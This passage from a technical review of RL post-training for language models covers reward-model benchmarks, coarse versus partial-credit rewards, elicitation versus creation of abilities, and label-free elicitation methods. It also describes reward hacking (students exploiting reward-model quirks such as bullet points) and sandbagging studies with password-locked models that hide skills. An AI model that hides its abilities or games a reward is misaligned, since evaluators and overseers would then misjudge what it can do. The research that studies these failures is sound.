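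Malik and colleagues used 17 of these reward models to train students with RL. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good students. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the student had different starting models (such as a reward model built on Llama Instruct and a Tulu student) or different training prompts, even if the reward model scored highly. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good results but not sufficient.

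Later studies mostly support this for RL. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four students with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the student's true improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that were unlikely to affect training usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but still not a reliable one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a 72-billion-parameter reward model produced a better student than a 7-billion-parameter one, which encouraged longer outputs. But a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better student.

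Reward model benchmarks do not always predict best-of-n results well either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. The best of the three benchmarks it compares had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with RL results.

One reason for the weak correlations may be that reward models can choose the right output for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that explain each choice. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were within a point of each other on three accuracy benchmarks. Yet a student trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising.

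On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had faulty explanations, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, when someone is upset about a failed presentation, a reward model might correctly choose the more sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A student can then earn more reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

The reward models' accuracy correlated with the students' final performance at 0.22 to 0.38. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if its explanation was also sound. These figures come from a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound explanations. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the explanations. The result is promising but needs testing on reward models from other teams.

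### When coarse scores help and when they stall

A pass/fail reward can have high variance. If a share p of the student's outputs pass, the variance is p × (1 − p), the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. It is 0.25 when half the outputs pass, but only about 0.01 when 1% do. Training on such coarse scores is therefore fastest when the student succeeds about half the time, and stalls when it almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

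Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this effect but does not remove it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, the size of GRPO's update is still proportional to the standard deviation. All else equal, a group of 16 responses with one pass moves the student about half as far as a group with eight passes.

Finer scores can also slow learning by rewarding mediocre outputs. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, the push towards an output is its probability multiplied by its advantage (here, its reward minus the average). Suppose a student writes a mediocre output 50% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, and the rest are bad. The rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1, so the average is −0.08:

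push towards the mediocre output = 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44

push towards the excellent output = 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011

The mediocre output gets about 40 times the push, so the student may stay with it for a very long time. If the mediocre output also gets −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, the push towards that output becomes slightly negative, and only the excellent output gains. A reward error that underrates a mediocre output can therefore help by keeping the student from getting stuck on it.

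Shang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same output, one of which might be to start with a verb. They gave either half a point for each instruction followed or a pass/fail reward that required both. When one instruction was much easier at first, half points sometimes led the model to learn only that one, while the pass/fail reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both kinds of reward usually worked.

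But in some cases, students learned both instructions quickly from half points, while pass/fail rewards failed. Shang and colleagues also cite a study in which students that almost never produced a fully correct output did better when training started with partial credit and switched to pass/fail later.

The length of training also affects which reward model is the better teacher. In a short run, a reward model that clearly separates the student's outputs may improve the student more than a more accurate one that scores them nearly alike. A longer run gives the student more time to exploit the reward model's errors, so accuracy on the student's own outputs and stopping in time both matter more.

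In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions from scores based on a checklist. Its true score, measured on a separate, harder test, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its checklist score kept rising to 72%. The reward model that looks best at step 240 may therefore not look best at step 600, so developers should test reward models over the full length of training they plan to use.

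## What happens when the ability is absent, rare or not shown

If none of the answers a model writes is correct, a pass/fail reward gives RL nothing to reinforce, even when the verifier is perfect. How often the model succeeds before training therefore limits what coarse feedback can do.

### The arithmetic of rare success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

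chance of a success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts gets at least one success in 57% of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups contain a success, and the groups without one give GRPO no training signal.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | Almost 100% |
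| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.7% |

There is no sharp cut-off in success rate below which RL stops working, because a run makes many attempts. A training step with 128 problems and eight attempts at each produces 1,024 answers, so a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time should get about one right, and learning can start from there, though slowly. The sail problem that worked well as a single training example avoided this difficulty because the untrained model already gave the listed answer on 6.3% of its attempts.

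False positives are especially harmful at this stage. If the verifier in this example also accepts 1% of wrong answers, it rewards about ten wrong answers in that step for every correct one.

### Whether RL adds abilities or only sharpens them

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model (one with pretraining only) solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

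A made-up test with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model reliable on problem A, but the model no longer solves problem B, which it used to solve occasionally. Its average score for one attempt has quadrupled, while the number of problems it can solve at all has fallen by half.

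Lucky guesses could also explain why base models do well with many attempts. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had written at least one sound solution. On the harder AIME 2024 exam, it had written sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The samples are small, but guessing seems to explain little of the result.

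Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. This might be because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, a model trained with standard RLVR learns nothing from problems where all its attempts fail, and those are the problems that most need a new way of reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve, so the networks could learn more when given information that a pass/fail mark does not contain.

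In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When the model from before RL tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. It succeeded fairly often, with 23.5% of single attempts correct. This is good evidence of elicitation on grade-school mathematics, but weak evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

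In another experiment, Du and colleagues graded the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in two ways. The strict grader accepted only correct answers in the required format, and the lenient one ignored the format. A short RL run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed lenient accuracy much less, so most of the early gain was in formatting. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

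### Getting the same results without training

If RL only makes a model's likely answers even likelier, a better way of sampling from the model before RL should work too. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by favouring whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. For example, if three possible answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling increases the first to 61% and reduces the others to 19% each.

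Nobody can list every possible answer to a mathematics problem, so Karan and Du approximate this process. Their program picks a random point in a draft answer, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. The method needs no answer key, but it uses extra computation for each answer. It nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and outperformed it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

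In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that this works less well on harder problems. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the MATH500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL. It gave no consistent improvement on recent AIME exams. Karan and Du's results may differ because their models included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH500 score rises sharply with almost any change to the prompt.

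Zhang and colleagues then looked for the decisions that RL had changed. They ran the untrained and RL-trained models side by side and compared their preferred next tokens. The two disagreed at only about 4% of positions. At those points the researchers inserted the RL-trained model's choice, and the untrained model wrote everything else. These are the results on 120 AIME problems:

| Who chooses the tokens | Correct with one attempt |
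|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% |
| Untrained model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Untrained model, with the RL-trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |

The base model wrote 96% of the text, with the RL-trained model supplying the rest, and came close to the RL-trained model's score. It therefore probably had most of the skills it needed, but it would not have chosen the decisive tokens on its own. Using its own most likely token at the same points helped much less, which suggests that RL did more than strengthen its existing tendencies. Each token from the RL-trained model also affects all the text after it, and answers became nearly twice as long.

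The combination also kept much of the untrained model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Some of the loss that Yue and colleagues observed with many attempts may therefore be avoidable.

### Evidence that RL can go further

Other experiments found that RL did extend what a model could solve. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that, after RL, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base model on pass@k, at every k up to 128, on two sets of competition problems. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models from the same project and found the opposite, so the effect may depend on the model.

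The effect of RL may also depend on the stage of training. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. That pattern fits a model that first learns to solve new problems, then spends a longer period becoming more reliable on them.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a study of prolonged RL by Liu and colleagues, as evidence that RL can expand a model's abilities. ProRL's gains included better performance on letter-grid puzzles that the base model did poorly on. But ProRL trained on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell what produced the new skill. Sun and colleagues therefore trained on one narrow family of problems at a time.

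The researchers based their problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in that language during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, a program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

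Training with a pass/fail reward made no progress because no program passed every test. The researchers then rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. If one faulty program passes two tests out of ten and another passes six, both get 0 under pass/fail, but they get 0.2 and 0.6 with partial credit, so GRPO can make the better one more likely.

Training with partial credit alone also stalled. After about 100 steps the reward stopped rising, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Sun and colleagues then switched to the pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles. The researchers call this "grokking", a term for a neural network suddenly learning a general solution after a long period with little visible progress.

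Partial credit ranked the failed programs and moved the model towards ones that were nearly right, until complete solutions became just common enough to appear in the samples. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce a success about once every 13 steps. The pass/fail reward then reinforced those successes, and the model could no longer earn reward with a program that passed only the easier tests.

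Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with some kinds of puzzle. Training on puzzles about recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, but training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model never found a complete solution, even with partial credit.

Whether the model acquired a new ability is debatable. The language was new, but searching for a sequence in a string is a standard programming exercise, so the model may have known the method and been unable to express it in that language. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned to combine skills that it had practised separately, solving 60–70% of some combined problems, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the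 problems that called for a different kind of solution.

### When many unreliable steps look like no ability

An ability can also seem absent because it requires several steps in a row. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem is

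0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%

If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole five-step problem becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%. Complete solutions become about 70 times as common, although each step is only a little more than twice as reliable.

Researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four made-up symbolic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations, which the models had not practised. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards. The average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

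Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, and it is one for someone who needs the whole problem solved. But RL produced it by strengthening single steps that the models could already do some of the time. The training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

A coarse reward may work on the parts of a task when it fails on the whole. In the five-step example, about 2% of groups of eight would contain a success if only the final answer were marked pass/fail, compared with 94% if one step were marked at a time. The feedback on each step is still only pass/fail, but someone has to know how to divide the task and be able to check each part.

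### Where elicitation ends

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers draw the line between eliciting and creating an ability in different places. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose basing it on a model's "accessible support", meaning everything the model can produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Under their definition, post-training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours already in that support more common, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to it.

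On this definition, the training method doesn't settle the matter. SFT can create an ability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model, and RL can merely elicit one. Li and Liu also show how elicitation can produce a very large change. They consider RL that maximises reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. For two answers, a and b, the best possible result is

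new odds of a over b = old odds × e^((reward of a − reward of b) / β)

Suppose answer a is correct and gets a reward of 1, answer b is wrong and gets 0, and the starting model writes b 1,000 times as often as a. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a over b by e^10, or about 22,000, so a becomes about 22 times as common as b. If the starting model wrote b a billion times as often as a, b would still be about 45,000 times as common after training. The formula also describes only the ideal result, and a real training run that never samples a provides no evidence that a has the higher reward.

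Whether training elicits an ability or creates it depends, on Li and Liu's definition, on the budget of attempts. The Manufactoria puzzles were out of reach with 128 attempts, so RL counts as having created the ability to solve them, but with a budget of a million attempts the same training might count as elicitation. Li and Liu accept this and ask researchers to say what made the new behaviour reachable, such as search, partial credit or outside information. This approach is more informative than a yes or no, but it means that no single experiment can settle the general dispute.

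Pass@k can only partly settle whether a base model has an ability. If the model solves a problem within a realistic number of attempts and its working is sound, it could already reach the solution before RL. Failure is much harder to interpret. A model that fails a problem in all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 17% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which is plenty for RL.

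Larger values of k narrow this uncertainty, but Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Every ability would then count as present. Two models given the same number of attempts may also use different amounts of computing. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the RL-trained model's answers were twice as long as the untrained model's, so each attempt used more computing.

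A developer can often choose how to train a model by measuring its success rate, without settling the dispute. If the model succeeds on a few per cent of attempts, pass/fail feedback can work. If thousands of attempts produce no successes, the developer needs similar but easier problems, demonstrations from someone who can do the task, or feedback that distinguishes between failures.

### Skills that a model has but does not show

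A model can also perform badly on a task that it is able to do well. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues studied this using password-locked models, which show a skill only when given a password. They could measure the full skill with the password, then compare it with how much came back without it. They tested mostly 7-billion-parameter models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

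On the three tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough, and 512 did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. In an Alignment Forum post about their study, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that this is because each multiple-choice answer carries so little information. Picking one of four options conveys at most two bits.

Demonstrations in one subject usually restored the skill in others. In mathematics, examples from one area were as effective as examples from all areas. Demonstrations also transferred between programming and mathematics. A developer may therefore not need demonstrations for every task on which a model underperforms, although transfer was less consistent for multiple-choice questions.

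Locked models trained on demonstrations from the weaker Llama-7B outperformed Llama-7B, probably through weak-to-strong generalization, but often remained far below their performance with the password. If a developer has only weak demonstrations, a model's score after training may seriously understate its ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL for cases where people can recognise a correct answer but can't write a good demonstration. In each of one method's 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers and the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best. Although each answer received only a pass/fail mark, the training restored most of the locked model's skill in programming and in explaining code errors, provided its starting performance was good enough. The training worked less well on mathematics when the model began with very few correct answers, and it failed when the model began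 by producing random tokens.

Finer rewards sped up this training somewhat but did not change the overall results much, probably because most of the locked models already produced some correct answers, which a pass/fail reward could reinforce. In the Manufactoria experiment, by contrast, training failed completely without partial credit and succeeded with it. Finer rewards help most when every answer would otherwise receive the same score.

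Locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. Their training had included examples of good answers to the same kinds of question, which probably made the skill easier to recover. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models that had learned to hide a skill from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to restore it as models that had first learned to use it openly.

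In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that was holding back. The same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model had been holding back.

Some models that nobody has deliberately locked also underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

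A single overall score can hide a gap in how well a model answers different groups of users. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly for one group and 40% of the same questions for another. Its average is 50%, which looks like the limit of its ability. Comparing the two groups shows that the model can do better, so the worse answers are probably not due to a lack of skill.

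## What a model learns when it is trained on its own labels

A model that already has an ability may be able to train on labels it produces itself, without any from people. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding a model for its confidence, or for agreeing with its own majority vote, often ended in collapse. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had more success with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that fit together across a whole set of examples, though such labels can still be false. On three standard tests, training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on correct or human labels.

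### How ICM chooses labels

A developer gives ICM a pretrained model, a set of claims to label true or false, and a simple rule about which labels contradict each other. ICM then searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. For each claim, the prompt contains all the other claims and their labels, and the model gives a probability for the missing label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the constant α sets its weight.

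Suppose there are four claims:

1. A whale is heavier than a horse.
2. A horse is heavier than a whale.
3. Paris has more people than Reims.
4. Reims has more people than Paris.

The rule is that exactly one of claims 1 and 2 is true, and exactly one of claims 3 and 4. With α set to 1 and made-up probabilities, four of the possible sets of labels score as follows:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
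|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |

The correct labels score highest. Without the penalty for contradictions, labelling everything true would score highest, because a model whose prompt contains only "true" labels gives a high probability to another "true". When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty, this kind of collapse almost always happened on one of their three tests but was rare on another. The second row reverses every label. The reversed labels follow as regular a pattern as the correct ones, and they score lower here only because the model has already learned what "true" and "false" mean.

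With thousands of claims, there are far too many sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few claims, usually eight, random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one that the rule links to a claim with a label. The search can also return to an earlier claim and correct it.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable, given the current labels.
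4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change with probability e^(change in score / temperature), and lower the temperature as the search goes on.

If a change lowers the score by 1, for instance, the search keeps it 61% of the time at a temperature of 2 but only 14% at 0.5. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the pretrained model on the final labels.

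### Results with no human labels

In the three tests, the model judges whether a solution to a GSM8K problem is correct, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true, and which of two responses in the Alpaca dataset is more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for the first test and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two.

| Test | Untrained model | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on other labels |
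|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca preferences | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Each example in the Alpaca training set had one person's judgement, while each test label was the majority view of four people. ICM therefore did better than noisy human labels, which are easier to beat than careful ones.

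ICM's labels contained errors, so Wen and colleagues compared them with correct labels to which they had added the same number of random errors. The ICM labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. Zhu and Kang, by contrast, found that rewarding a model's own mistakes is harmful. The results may differ because labels in a prompt only have to indicate which concept the developer wants, and labels that match the model's own understanding do this more clearly.

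Wen and colleagues also wanted a task on which models are better than people, so they chose guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators averaged about 60%.

### An assistant trained without human preferences

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to build a reward model for a chat assistant. They labelled about 6,000 pairs of responses by using ICM with Claude 3 Haiku, and trained an initial reward model on these labels. They used that model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained the final reward model on the resulting data. RL with the final reward model turned the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku into an assistant. This assistant won 60% of comparisons with one whose reward model was trained on human labels, with another reward model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge.

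The January 2026 revision of the paper replaced this experiment with one on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two assistants no longer differed in average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were more accurate.

Tests of the reward models alone showed a similar change. With 5,000 pairs, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse than them on Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model learned something from the human labels that the weaker one could not, whereas the case for a little supervision predicts that better labels matter less for stronger models. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most reward models did little better than chance, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 66% with human labels. When only 512 human labels were available, ICM's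 5,000 free labels still produced a better reward model.

### When the concept is not prominent

ICM cannot find a concept that the task does not suggest. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They prompted the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM predicted the person's preferences no better than guessing, since nothing about the quality of a poem suggests such a rule.

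In a more natural example, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models. On a collection of everyday judgements, ICM's labels matched those of crowd workers at least 81% of the time, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. On common-sense morality questions from another collection, ICM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96%. But on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, the same model's accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%. The utilitarian concept may be less prominent in the model, or the model may be worse at weighing consequences.

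### Simpler methods that recover most of the gain

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of ICM produce its results. The first test put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which recovered 53–93% of the gap between the model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example came within one point of accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples still show the model what the task is and what form an answer takes.

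They then added two steps. One, bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as labelled examples in the next. The other makes the predictions consistent. For example, if two solutions to a problem give different answers and the model rates both as probably correct, only the one it is more confident about counts as correct. Together these steps recovered 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% of the gap in fine-tuning.

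The simple methods never directly maximise mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may raise it indirectly. In the comments on a LessWrong post also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored the follow-up doubted that maximising mutual predictability contributes much to ICM's results. Another researcher, who was replicating ICM, thought that consistency and the concept named in the prompt, such as "truthfulness", mattered more.

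Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original tests:

- The prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models expect a number. Given "The capital of France is" and a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved accuracy somewhat, so part of the original gain came from a low starting point.
- On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct labels. All the true answers to a question had to share one label, and all the false answers the other. If the model recognised one answer as false, it could therefore get the rest right without knowing anything about them.
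- When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. A developer without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

The TruthfulQA problem is the most serious because label information leaked into that result, so it was not label-free. The GSM8K and Alpaca results don't depend on this leak, and the simple methods nearly match them.

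The number of training examples also matters. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that the model learns something new in larger runs, whereas its own labels can only bring out what it already has.

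Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They consider the probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers:

P(all answers) = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × …

They prove that, within a certain family of methods, favouring high-probability sets gives the best guaranteed accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the real world. The text the model learned from already contained the supervision, so the method can favour a falsehood if it fits coherently with the rest of that text.

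### Finding whatever stands out most

This danger was known before ICM. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's internal activity. It takes each question with "yes" and with "no" attached, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to give each version a probability of being true. No labels are involved. The probe minimises

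(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. The hope was that few features inside a model other than truth would meet both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes/no property can satisfy these conditions perfectly. They added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. A probe that answers "yes" for every prompt ending in "Banana" and "no" for every prompt ending in "Shed" has a loss of zero. In their experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, several label-free methods learned to detect which word had been added, and their accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%. When each prompt instead included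 the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods learned Alice's opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem. Wen and colleagues offer mutual predictability as a solution, and ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points on their three tests. But labels that follow Alice's opinion are also easy to predict from one another, and none of those tests included such a distraction.

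### Truth against a stronger signal

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests that did. They compared prompting methods, including bootstrapping, with probes such as CCS. They also tried easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on easy labelled examples (here, whether one number is larger than another) and applies it to a harder task. All the models were versions of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained.

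One set of tests added an irrelevant feature to GSM8K. Each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the feature favoured one of them at random:

| Added feature | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one answer | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |

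The professor probably did the most harm because an expert's opinion is more prominent to a language model than punctuation or tense.

In other tests, the competing feature was already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two are unrelated. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method still did when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. On a set of news comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least about as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

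In these results, clearly naming the concept in the prompt helps, but the method may still find a different concept if that one divides the examples more sharply.

### Training sets with few bad cases

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of true and false claims, but real safety data may contain hardly any bad cases. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

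When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalization does not use them, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

Canavan and colleagues say in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that performance was already low on the balanced set, partly because of distracting features such as length. A method might also have picked up on the writer's style, because a weaker model had written some of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

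One reason to expect probes to fail on unbalanced data is that, before training, researchers subtract the average activity for all the "yes" versions and for all the "no" versions to remove the effect of the word itself. If every claim in the set is correct, every "yes" version is true and every "no" version is false, so the subtraction may remove the signal for truth as well. On GSM8K, probes got significantly worse when every solution was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as on balanced data, which this argument does not explain.

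### Questions without a factual answer

Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model could know. A good method would be unsure about these. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, and compared how widely each method's scores varied on the two kinds of claim:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of the mixed scores

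Relative confidence is 50% if a method gives political opinions the same range of scores as mathematics. If the mathematics scores instead have a variance of 4, the political scores have a variance of 0.25, and both have the same average, relative confidence is 2 / 2.125, or 94%.

Every method without access to the correct labels scored below 60%, even though some were good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics, partly because the test mixed the two subjects in a way few real datasets would.

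### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve results. First, they combined up to 256 probes, hoping that if each found a different concept, the combination might include the right one. They reversed a probe's votes if it disagreed with the rest more often than not. Second, they used easy labelled examples to try to steer a label-free method away from the wrong concept. They either trained one probe on both the supervised and label-free objectives or gave more weight to the probes that did well on the easy examples.

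Neither was reliable. Some combinations avoided following political leaning on LIAR, but similar ones still followed toxicity on the news comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, one combination became less accurate at mathematics. If most of the probes have learned the same wrong concept, voting will select that concept.

The study did not test ICM, any method that fine-tunes the model, or weak-to-strong training. Bootstrapping is the closest substitute for ICM, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that its labels were often about as accurate as ICM's. The results therefore give strong reason to doubt that ICM would pass these tests, but they do not prove that it would fail.

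### Silent failure

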